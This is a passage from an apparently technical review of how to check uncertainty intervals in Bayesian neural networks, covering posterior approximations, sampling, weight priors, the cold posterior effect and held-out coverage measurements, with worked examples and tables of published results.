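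The chains' predictions also still disagreed somewhat. The most probable label from one chain matched that from the other two combined on 94.0% of test images, which indicates how precise the reference is. Methods that need less compute came fairly close to that figure. The best stochastic-gradient sampler matched the reference on 92.7% of images, the deep ensemble on 91.5% and mean-field inference on 88.8%.

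Being closer to the reference did not make a method better calibrated. The sampled posterior was somewhat underconfident, meaning that its labels were right more often than its probabilities implied. The deep ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated, although mean-field predictions were further from the reference than those of any other Bayesian method tested. Replacing a well-calibrated approximation with a more exact posterior could therefore make the stated probabilities less accurate.

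### Whether an approximation updates as Bayes' rule requires

Without a reference posterior, we can still test for properties that every exact posterior has. One is coherence between present and future forecasts. Suppose a program forecasts an output, draws a simulated observation from that forecast, updates on it as if it were real, and forecasts again. Averaged over many simulated observations, the new forecasts must equal the original one, because the simulated observations contain no new information.

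In the earlier Gaussian example, with prior N(0, 1) and one observation y, the forecast for the next observation is N(y/2, 1.5). After an imagined observation z drawn from that forecast, it becomes N((y + z)/3, 1.333). Averaging over z gives back a mean of y/2 and a variance of 1.333 + 1.5/9 = 1.5. If an approximation gets every mean right but halves every posterior variance, its first forecast has variance 1.25, while its averaged updated forecast has variance 1.167 + 1.25/9 = 1.31, so the forecast widens without any new data.

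Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested whether posterior approximations have three properties of Bayesian models: updating consistently, retaining old data when new data arrive in sequence, and keeping forecasts the same without new information. They used artificial regression problems and real image classification. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, violated these requirements. Pituk and colleagues advise particular care when a network has to learn from new data after deployment.

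*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that forecasts keep this consistency over any number of updates when the updating is exact. The proof relies on an assumption that variational and Laplace approximations do not satisfy, and the paper concludes that these approximations forget. The proof alone does not show this, because forecasts could stay consistent even when the assumption fails. The experiments by Pituk and colleagues are better evidence that forgetting occurs.

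A follow-up by Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, provides a measure of how large the violation is. The incoherence ratio is

Ψ = (distance between the current forecast and the average updated forecast)² / (average squared distance of the updated forecasts from their average)

An exact posterior has Ψ = 0. At Ψ = 1, the systematic shift is as large as the variation caused by the imagined data and any randomness in the updating. Computing the ratio requires no held-out data, but it does require updating the model for every imagined observation, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

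Reason and colleagues tested eight approximate models, including Laplace approximations, variational methods, deep ensembles and dropout, on 1,000 artificial classification problems. They used each model to choose which batch of points to label next, once with each of two formulas for the expected gain in information. The formulas are equivalent under exact updating. For the approximate models, they gave different batches in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. For exact Bayesian inference over a large fixed set of networks, they always gave the same batch.

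The average loss per disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and not on Ψ. Two models with about the same incoherence, a mean-field network and a network trained to imitate Bayesian updating, differed almost ninefold in this loss. Coherence does not guarantee coverage either, because an exact posterior is coherent even when its likelihood is wrong. In the first noise example of the previous section, where the engineer assumed half the real noise level, Ψ would be zero and coverage 67%. A high ratio shows that the computation departs from Bayes' rule, so the user cannot rely on theorems about exact posteriors to justify the intervals.

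### Sampling in 2026

The most direct evidence that better sampling improves coverage comes from small networks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) used a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample networks with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units. On a data set of aerofoil noise measurements, a few samples or a single chain gave intervals that were too narrow. Coverage came close to the nominal level as they increased the samples per chain and the number of chains, up to about ten chains.

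ReLU networks were much harder to sample. Many chains got stuck almost at once and predicted worse than a linear model. Sommer and colleagues solved this by starting each chain from a network trained in the usual way. This method amounts to a deep ensemble with sampling around each member, and it needed only 100 warm-up steps, compared with 10,000 for the best chains started from random weights.

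They also disagree with the usual convergence check. In their well-calibrated networks, the chains gave noticeably different predictions, so a high R-hat across chains did not indicate bad intervals. They recommend splitting each chain into four parts and comparing the parts, and following each chain's predictive score as samples accumulate. These checks can show that a chain has settled, but not that the samples represent the posterior. If one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another 10%, but five of ten chains start in each and stay there, the pooled sample gives the regions equal weight, and every chain passes. Near-nominal coverage is still useful to know, but it doesn't show that the program computed the posterior.

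*The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) compiles results for larger networks from recent papers. The baseline is a deep ensemble for the first two networks, an average of weights along the training path for the third, and ordinary training for the fourth.

| Network and task | Sampled weights | Score | Baseline | Sampling | Does the score measure coverage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
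| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log predictive density, higher is better | −0.30 | −0.26 | No |
| | | Accuracy | 90% | 91% | No |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log predictive density, higher is better | −0.99 | −0.77 | No |
| | | Accuracy | 77% | 77% | No |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood, lower is better | 0.56 | 0.31 | No |
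| | | Calibration error, lower is better | 0.014 | 0.005 | Partly |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text, higher is better | 0.80 | 0.95 | No |
| | | Loss on English text, lower is better | 4.20 | 4.40 | No |

Only the calibration error compares stated probabilities with how often they are right, and it does not measure how often 95% label sets contain the correct label. The log scores depend on both accuracy and confidence, so a narrower forecast can score better than the exact one, as the cubic example showed. The Llama 3 samples omit uncertainty about the other 97% of the weights.

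Some of the gains are small enough to depend on the set-up. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), the source for the first two networks, also reports a comparison using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the same sampler scored −0.35 with 88.6% accuracy, below the ensemble's figures in the table. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that large ensembles of ordinary networks generally outperform large ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks.

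Sommer and Rügamer argue that bad starting points and too few samples now usually cause more error than the approximations inside the sampler. The number of samples matters especially for intervals. With 4,000 independent samples, the share of posterior probability below the estimated 2.5% point has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. With 100 independent samples, it is about 1.6 points. Successive samples from a chain are seldom independent. More samples also mean more computation for every prediction, since the user has to run each sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding as with a single network, even when run in parallel. They consider finding a suitable convergence test for Bayesian neural networks an open problem.

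### Diagnostics to ask for

The most informative check repeats the simulation from the Stan manual with the approximation in place of the exact posterior. The developer counts how often the 95% interval contains the simulated curve at a chosen input. A clear departure from 95% means the computation is wrong. With 400 simulated data sets, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 1.1 percentage points. A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass this check, so the developer should check that the intervals narrow as data accumulate.

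A reader deciding whether to trust an interval can also ask for the following:

- A comparison with long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a smaller network and a subset of the data. It should include inputs in gaps between clusters, where mean-field inference and dropout failed.
- The number of chains, how the developer chose their starting weights, and whether the developer discarded any. For their comparison of prediction errors, Sommer and colleagues kept only the chains that beat a linear model.
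- R-hat for the predictions, both across chains and within each chain. If it is low within chains but high across them, the chains have settled in different regions, and the interval depends on how many started near each one.
- The interval's end points, recomputed from half the chains and from half the samples in each chain. A large change shows that the sample is too small.
- The incoherence ratio, if the network will receive new data after deployment or choose which data to collect.

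## Checking the prior and the posterior temperature

Even with the right likelihood and an accurately computed posterior, an interval depends on the prior where the data are weak. Most users give every weight an independent Gaussian prior because it is convenient, and few know which functions this prior makes likely, although they can find out before they see any outputs.

### What a prior on weights implies about functions

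Suppose each weight of the electricity network has the prior N(0, 1). At x = 0, a hidden unit outputs tanh(a), whose square averages 0.394 under this prior. The network's terms are uncorrelated, so with H hidden units

variance of f(0, w) = Var(c) + H × Var(v) × 0.394

With three hidden units, the curve's height at x = 0 has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is reasonable if the engineer has rescaled the readings to a standard deviation of about 1. With 1,000 hidden units, the same prior gives a standard deviation of 20, and about 92% of its curves are more than 2 away from zero at that point. Giving the output weights a variance of 1/H instead of 1 brings the standard deviation to 1.2 at any width.

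Deeper networks have no such simple formula, but sampling works for all of them. The engineer draws a few hundred sets of weights from the prior, runs each network on her real temperatures and plots the curves. She compares them with what she knows about buildings. If many of the curves show negative use, exceed what the supply cable can carry or double between 20 and 21 degrees, she should change the prior.

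Single functions drawn from the prior need checking as well as their average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, from an N(0, 1) prior and ran the sampled networks on the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for all the photographs, although the ten classes are equally common. Averaged over 100 sampled networks, the probabilities were close to uniform, so the problem would not have been visible from the average alone. A prior that scales the variance to the size of each layer gave similar results.

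Samples from the prior do not show what the posterior will look like. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), the scale of the Gaussian prior completely determined how confident the sampled ResNet-20 networks were before training, but had almost no effect on their confidence after training.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their predictions. They varied the prior variance for the photographs and for film reviews, using short runs of 40 samples each. A very small variance did worse, but a wide range worked well, and every variance they tried beat ordinary training. Accuracy on the film reviews was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. They conclude that the network's architecture matters more than the prior distribution over its weights.

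For most weights, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's, so the data had done little to constrain each weight individually. The network can still predict well on average in that situation, but that does not show that its intervals have the right width.

### Coverage under a wrong prior

For linear regression, a theorem gives the coverage under a wrong prior. Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, study regressions in which the number of coefficients grows and all coefficients have the same prior. The information about each coefficient stays limited as the data grow, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply and the prior keeps affecting the posterior. This can happen even with far more observations than coefficients, if each coefficient has a weak effect.

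Their interval is for a weighted sum of the coefficients in which no single one dominates, such as the mean outcome for a new case. In the limit, its coverage is

P( |Z| ≤ 1.96 × √(posterior variance / actual mean squared error) )

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Both quantities in the ratio refer to the weighted sum, and the coverage is an average over true coefficients drawn from their real distribution. If that distribution equals the prior, the ratio is 1 and coverage is 95%.

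The table gives the formula's results for uncorrelated inputs and a prior that is uniform between −1 and 1. The data carry as much information about each coefficient as a single observation with noise variance 1.

| True coefficients | Their variance | Posterior variance | Actual mean squared error | Coverage of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between −1 and 1, as assumed | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% |
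| Two thirds are 0, the rest −1 or 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 94.9% |
| Half are 0, half come from N(0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 90% |
| −1, 0 and 1 equally often | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 86% |
| All are 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.07 | over 99.9% |

The posterior variance hardly changes from row to row, so the user cannot detect poor coverage from the interval's width. Coverage here depends mainly on the prior's spread. A prior with the wrong shape but the right variance barely reduces coverage, because the sum averages over many coefficients. An interval for a single coefficient would depend more on the shape.

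Correlated inputs change these figures somewhat. Lee and colleagues measure the correlation with a number λ between −1 and 1. As λ goes from −0.9 to 0.9, coverage for the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 falls from 87% to 83% with the wrong prior, and from 97% to 92% with the correct prior but a mean-field approximation. In this example, therefore, the wrong prior harms coverage more than the approximation does.

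Coverage for one fixed set of coefficients can also be well above or below the average in the table, because the posterior mean has a bias that does not vanish as the data grow.

With 1,000 coefficients, the data can reveal an error in the prior's spread. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the least-squares estimates should have a variance of 1.33 if the prior is right and 1.67 if the coefficients are −1, 0 and 1 equally often, a difference that a user would easily see. The same check is much harder for a network because its weights do not have separate estimates like these.

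One substitute is to compare the prior with the weights of networks trained on similar tasks. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) did this for Q-learning, a method in which a network learns from rewards to predict how valuable each action is. The weights of one layer, pooled over 18 tasks, had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. This comparison can expose a prior that excludes typical networks, but it cannot show that the prior gives functions the right spread, because trained weights also depend on the starting weights and the optimiser.

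### The cold posterior effect

The posterior temperature offers an indirect test of the prior, likelihood and computation together. A cold posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Its formula raises the product of likelihood and prior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1, every observation counts ten times and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its variance. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the highest peak. Some developers raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T. This is common in variational inference, where it is easy to overlook. The training program maximises

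(average of log p(D | w) under q) − λ × KL(q, prior)

where q is the fitted distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wenzel and colleagues show that setting λ below 1 amounts to approximating a posterior whose likelihood has temperature T = λ.

If the model, prior and computation are all correct, T = 1 should predict best on average. In the simulation from the Stan manual, a new observation y′ follows p(y′ | D) given data D. The expected log score of any other forecast q(y′) is lower by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. If a colder posterior predicts better, at least one of the model, prior and computation is probably wrong.

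The conclusion is only probable because the result is an average over the prior. In the Gaussian example with prior N(0, 1) and one observation y, the posterior at temperature T is N(y/2, T/2). The best temperature for predicting a new observation is 0.5 if θ is 0 and 5 if θ is 3. A single data set can therefore favour a cold posterior even when nothing is wrong, but this would not explain why cold posteriors predict better on many unrelated tasks.

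Wenzel and colleagues sampled ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They trained on 50,000 photographs and randomly flipped and shifted copies of them, gave every weight an N(0, 1) prior, and averaged 27 sampled networks. At temperature T = 1, the average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. It did better below T = 0.1, including at T = 0.0001. A second network, which classified film reviews, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

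They then tried to rule out faults in the sampling. With small networks and data simulated from the prior, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both performed best at T = 1, as the theory requires. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on the real data. More samples would not have removed it either, since T = 1 still did not perform best when they extrapolated to infinitely many networks.

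The effect was already present in earlier work. Wenzel and colleagues list four papers that sampled deep networks at temperatures of 0.2 or lower, in one case because of an implementation mistake, and they knew of no published deep Bayesian network that worked well at T = 1.

### Augmented data and curated labels

Izmailov and colleagues reran that sampler on CIFAR-10 with and without the altered photographs (data augmentation). They also tried two ways of normalising each layer's outputs, because batch normalisation makes the output for one photograph depend on others in the same batch. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct label.

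| Set-up | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Loss, T = 1 | Loss, T = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

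With augmentation, cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Without it, cooling did harm under both kinds of normalisation.

Marek and colleagues credit the explanation to a paper by Kapoor and co-authors. At each training step, an altered copy replaces the original photograph, so all the variants of a photograph together count as one observation. Because the variants carry more information than one observation, the likelihood is too flat, and a temperature below 1 compensates. Adding the copies as separate observations, as described earlier, overstates the information they carry and makes the likelihood too sharp.

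But augmentation cannot be the whole cause. According to Marek and colleagues, Nabarro and co-authors built a version of augmentation that respects Bayes' rule, and the effect remained. The effect had also appeared in the film-review network, which used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues did not find it in that network when they used a more exact sampler. Of the six temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. This suggests that the earlier result came partly from the approximate sampler. But they also used a much narrower prior, with a variance of about 1/40 instead of 1, so the comparison does not separate the sampler's influence from the prior's.

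Aitchison gives another explanation, based on how people assemble benchmark data. Suppose S people label each photograph independently and the curators keep it only if all of them agree. If each person chooses a given label with probability p, all of them choose it with probability pˢ. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power S, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1/S.

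In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. Both datasets were curated, but neither showed the effect without augmentation. Noci and colleagues then simulated stronger curation by randomly drawing several labels for each photograph from a trained network and keeping only the photographs whose labels agreed. The effect appeared when they curated both the training and test photographs this way, but not when they curated only the training photographs.

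A hospital may train a network on scans whose diagnosis several doctors agreed on, then use it for every patient, including those with ambiguous scans. A posterior temperature tuned on the agreed cases could make the network overconfident about the ambiguous ones.

### Errors in the likelihood and the prior

With either augmentation or curation, the usual likelihood can overstate the noise in the labels. Noci and colleagues cite Adlam and co-authors, who found the cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression when the model overestimated the noise. The posterior can be computed exactly in that setting, so a poor approximation cannot have caused the effect.

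In the earlier example of a constant estimated with the wrong noise level, if the engineer assumes a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, the posterior variance is four times the estimate's actual variance. A temperature of 1/4 therefore restores the nominal 95% coverage for the constant. The interval for a new reading still covers 99.99%, because it includes the assumed noise. If she assumes 1 when it is really 2, she needs a temperature of 4 to restore the constant's coverage.

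In regression, a user can correct the noise level directly by changing σ. The usual likelihood for classification has no such setting, so the temperature takes its place. The algebra shows what it assumes. If the network gives class k the probability p_k, the tempered likelihood for that label is

p_k^(1/T) = [p_k^(1/T) / S] × S, where S = Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The term in square brackets is a set of probabilities sharper than the original ones. The factor S does not depend on the recorded label, so it can count as part of the prior. At T = 0.1, S is 1 when the network is certain and 10⁻⁹ when it gives ten classes equal probability. Cooling therefore adds a strong prior belief that each training photograph has an unambiguous label.

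Marek and colleagues expressed this belief explicitly, at T = 1, with a prior that favours confident predictions on the training photographs. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice, fails because its density grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the posterior over the weights doesn't integrate to a finite value. After they capped the density, the prior performed nearly as well as a cold posterior. The same error can thus count as a fault in either the likelihood or the prior, depending on which one the user corrects.

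The prior over weights may also independently cause the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 house-number photographs, without augmentation. The effect appeared in these subsets and was stronger in smaller ones, where the prior has more influence. Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature at every subset size, so it cannot explain why the effect was stronger in smaller subsets.

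They saw the same pattern with two overlapping clusters of points, for which a straight line is the best boundary. A small network's boundary was simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gives too much probability to complicated functions. The boundary may be simpler partly because cooling the whole posterior also narrows the prior. But in experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, changing only the prior variance did not remove the effect at any value they tried.

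Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. Noci and colleagues report that Fortuin and co-authors found that heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, the type used for images, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Correlated priors improved predictions in convolutional networks without weakening the effect.

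Lower temperatures also worked better outside image classification, in van der Vaart and colleagues' Q-learning experiments, which used no augmentation. This was true even on the one game where they had tuned their method at T = 1. A Laplace prior improved performance. The Gaussian likelihood was wrong as well, since the prediction errors often failed tests for a Gaussian distribution.

A wrong model can favour a warmer posterior as well as a colder one. Zhang (2024), in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that the cold posterior effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, fits the training data less closely than it should. In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example, the posterior overfits and a warmer one helps. Zhang also shows that posteriors at other temperatures are ordinary Bayesian posteriors for some other likelihood and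 prior. A user can therefore infer from the best temperature that the posterior underfits, but not which assumption caused it.

The cold posterior effect is the improvement in a network's predictions when the posterior temperature is set below 1. Noci and colleagues produced it with simulated data curation, data augmentation or smaller samples, each on its own. They do not expect a single cause or a simple fix.

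### How much depends on the approximation

The approximation to the posterior can also produce the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Odgers and co-authors, which shows that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions even while it underestimates the variance of the weights. Cooling the posterior partly corrects this overestimate.

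In the straight-line example of the previous section, the mean-field interval was too wide at 20 degrees, far too narrow at 0 degrees and too narrow at 35 degrees. A posterior temperature of 0.52 would restore 95% coverage at 20 degrees, but it would reduce coverage from 37% to 27% at 0 degrees and from 78% to 62% at 35 degrees. A single posterior temperature scales every width by the same factor, so it cannot narrow some intervals and widen others.

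Cheng and colleagues compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. They used three sets of images: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They tried Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t priors at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without augmentation. The seven methods were of three kinds:

- Two mean-field variational methods.
- A Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights near the peak. They ran it only with the priors that the software supported.
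- Four particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart, either in their weights or in their outputs.

The choice of method affected the results much more than the choice among the four priors, which made little difference at any temperature. Lowering the temperature markedly improved the mean-field methods, but they were generally the weakest even at their best temperatures. Temperature also affected the Laplace approximation, though its results varied with the measure. Temperature hardly affected particle methods that separate the networks by their weights, and had slightly more effect on those that separate them by their outputs. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training.

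Since the data, likelihoods and priors were the same, these differences must come from the approximations and their training. The prior could still affect coverage, however, because Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior family fixed, and in the regression example scale mattered far more for coverage than shape. A crude approximation may also hide the prior's influence. Cheng and colleagues note that Fortuin and co-authors found that heavy-tailed priors helped when sampling, but that the choice of prior made little difference with mean-field inference.

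Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and only then compare simple families of prior. This advice is sensible for the scores they measured, which were accuracy, log-likelihood, calibration error and the Brier score (a squared error for probabilities). They did not measure how often label sets with a stated probability contain the correct label.

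### Why better scores at low temperature do not show better coverage

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the most probability, so it can rise while the stated probabilities get worse. Log-likelihood, as in the cubic example, depends on both the stated uncertainty and how well the forecast is centred. For example, a Gaussian forecast whose errors and stated variance both have the value 1 in variance terms has 95% intervals with exactly 95% coverage. A second forecast, with an error variance of 0.5 but a stated variance of 0.3, has a better average log-likelihood (−1.15 against −1.42), yet its 95% intervals cover only 87%. Cooling can therefore raise the log-likelihood while making the intervals too narrow, if it improves the centre enough.

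The gap is larger for intervals around the function itself. The next table again uses observations with noise variance 1 and the prior N(0, 1) on their mean θ. The model and prior are correct, and the figures are averages over the prior.

| Temperature | 95% interval for θ, any number of observations | 95% interval for a new observation, after 1 observation | 95% interval for a new observation, after 100 observations |
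| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 93% | 94.9% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 90% | 94.9% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 89% | 94.9% |

Cooling does not change the posterior mean, so the squared error of the predictions is the same in every row. After 100 observations, nearly all the width of the predictive interval comes from noise, and temperatures of 1 and 0.01 score almost the same on held-out readings. This fits a theorem by McLatchie and co-authors, which van der Vaart and colleagues cite, that temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. But the interval for θ is ten times too narrow at 0.01, so a user who needs an interval for the function cannot choose its temperature from predictive scores.

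Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling lowered calibration error for both of their networks. This is better evidence than a gain in accuracy, because calibration error is closer to what a user of label sets needs. But calibration error averages over many cases and usually considers only the most probable label, whereas the coverage of a 95% label set also depends on the less probable ones. Different measures can also favour different temperatures. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1, but slightly lower calibration error at colder temperatures.

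Developers should therefore report the temperature behind their intervals, including any factor λ in a variational method. At a temperature other than 1, the proof that credible intervals have their nominal coverage on average over the prior no longer applies to the stated prior and likelihood. The simulation check from the previous section is also unsuitable, because an accurately computed cold posterior should fail it. Developers can still run that check at T = 1 to test the program, but they have to measure the coverage of the cold intervals on real data not used to choose the temperature.

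## Measuring coverage on held-out data

Each check so far tests for one kind of error, but errors can occur together and some can partly cancel, as when a cold posterior offsets an overstated noise level. A developer can measure their combined effect by counting how often the intervals contain held-out outputs. This count is valid even if the prior, the likelihood and the sampler are all wrong, provided the test cases come from the same process as the cases the network will be used on.

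### The procedure

For regression intervals with a nominal level of 95%, the developer should take these steps:

1. Set some cases aside before training and use them for nothing else. If they also help to choose the network's size, prior or temperature, the measured coverage will tend to look better than it really is.
2. At each test input, compute the 95% interval for a new observation, with the output noise included.
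3. Count the intervals that contain the observed output, and average the intervals' widths.
4. Repeat the count within groups that matter, such as hot hours.

For a classifier, the developer builds a 95% label set for each test case. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the recorded label, and width is the average number of labels in a set.

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a network's intervals are useful. An engineer could ignore the temperature and always report the range that holds the middle 95% of the training readings. This range would contain about 95% of new readings, and if the readings were Gaussian, it would be 3.92 standard deviations wide. The network's intervals are useful only if they are much narrower than this at the same coverage.

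Measured coverage also has sampling error. With n independent test cases and a true coverage of c, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n). At 95% coverage, 1,000 test cases give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a result between about 93.6% and 96.4% is consistent with the nominal level. In a subgroup of 50, the standard error is 3.1 points. When coverage is right, such a group has 2.5 misses on average and six or more in about 4% of cases, so six misses is a sensible threshold for flagging a group. If the true coverage were 86%, as in the noisy half of the unequal-noise example, a group of 50 would reach that threshold only about 72% of the time. Fifty cases provide little evidence that intervals are too wide, because correct 95% intervals have no misses in 8% of such groups. A developer who tests twenty groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm.

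Dependence between test cases increases the standard error. With the hourly correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, 1,000 consecutive hours give only about as much information as 320 independent ones, so the standard error is 1.2 points instead of 0.7.

### Nine regression datasets

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured coverage on nine standard regression datasets, covering subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and power plants, and averaged each result over 20 splits of the data. They tried 100 random settings of the network and its training and chose among them by squared error on validation data, so they tuned for accuracy rather than coverage, as many developers would. The table gives the results for a nominal level of 95%, with interval widths in standard deviations of the training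 outputs.

| Method | Lowest and highest coverage | Average coverage | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational inference | 91% to 98% | 96% | 1.55 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 86% to 99% | 96% | 1.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36% to 92% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 39% to 92% | 63% | 0.50 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 9% to 27% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Gaussian process | 89% to 99.9% | 96% | 1.86 |
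| Linear regression | 90% to 96% | 94% | 2.23 |

On average, linear regression's coverage was slightly closer to 95% than variational inference's, but its intervals were over 40% wider. The networks' main advantage was their narrower intervals, which a comparison of coverage alone would not have shown.

Dropout and ensembles probably had low coverage because their intervals left out the noise in the observations. Kompa and colleagues took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the ensemble networks' predictions as the ends of the interval, and did the same with 200 dropout predictions. They describe no step that adds output noise. If each network outputs a single value, as their description suggests, these are intervals for the function, but the study compared them with noisy observations.

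For variational inference, they calculated the intervals from "approximate variances". They do not say whether these include the noise, but the interval widths suggest that the noise is included. On the power plant data, the variational intervals were 1.00 wide, close to the 1.05 of linear regression, whose prediction intervals include noise. The ensemble's intervals were only 0.25 wide.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. The variational intervals covered 96.3% of the power plant outputs, which implies that the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 0.24 if they are Gaussian. With errors of that size, an interval 0.25 wide centered on the prediction would cover about 39% of outputs, and the ensemble covered 40%. Missing noise is therefore enough to explain the ensemble's result on this dataset. For dropout, the same calculation gives 52%, but the measured coverage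 was 43%, so something else must also have lowered it.

The study is good evidence that the spread of an ensemble's predictions is not a 95% interval for a new observation, which is useful because developers can easily treat it as one. But the study does not show that ensembles estimate uncertainty about the function worse than variational inference does, and it does not measure how well their intervals would cover new observations if they included the noise.

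### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in principle by giving every network a second output for the noise level. They used one artificial and four real datasets, with 30 to 500 training cases, and repeated each experiment on 50 random training sets. Their intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%. The table shows the average coverage of four of their methods at the largest training size for each dataset.

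| Dataset | Training cases | Dropout | Ensemble | Variational inference | SWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 500 | 84% | 56% | 77% | 56% |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 200 | 92% | 81% | 86% | 92% |
| Concrete strength | 500 | 59% | 39% | 55% | 51% |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 500 | 85% | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Yacht resistance | 100 | 76% | 89% | 80% | 94% |

Most of these figures are well below 90%, so a noise output is not enough by itself. On most datasets, the intervals from a single ordinarily trained network covered almost none of the held-out values, because its noise estimate collapsed towards zero during training, which can increase the likelihood. An ensemble of such networks gets nearly all of its interval width from their disagreement, which shrinks as the data increase. On the artificial data, with outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's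 average interval width fell from 0.64 with 30 training cases to 0.44 with 500. Because of the noise in those data, even a forecaster who knew the true curve would need an average width of about 0.71.

The variational intervals may also have been too narrow because the posterior was cold. In a check with 100 training cases, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the Kullback–Leibler term by factors from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Bayes' rule requires a factor of 1 if the training objective sums over the observations and 0.01 if it averages over them. All the factors in that check are smaller than both values, so they all give a cold posterior.

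SWAG is another example of why coverage should be reported with interval width. With 30 artificial training cases, its intervals had 92% coverage, closer to the nominal level than dropout's 60%. But they were on average twelve times as wide as dropout's, and this result excludes the 42% of training runs that failed.

Coverage also varied between training sets. With 50 artificial training cases, the standard deviation of coverage across training sets, measured on the same 360 test cases, was 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG. The binomial formula does not include this variation. A developer deploying one trained network needs only that network's coverage, but one who wants to recommend a method, or who retrains often, should measure coverage over several training sets.

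Other recent results are more favourable. In the regression experiments of *Variational bagging*, 95% predictive intervals from variational networks had about 93% coverage. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares several approximations on a regression with uneven noise. Coverage was closest to the nominal levels for a flexible form of variational inference, and the standard Laplace approximation was the most conservative.

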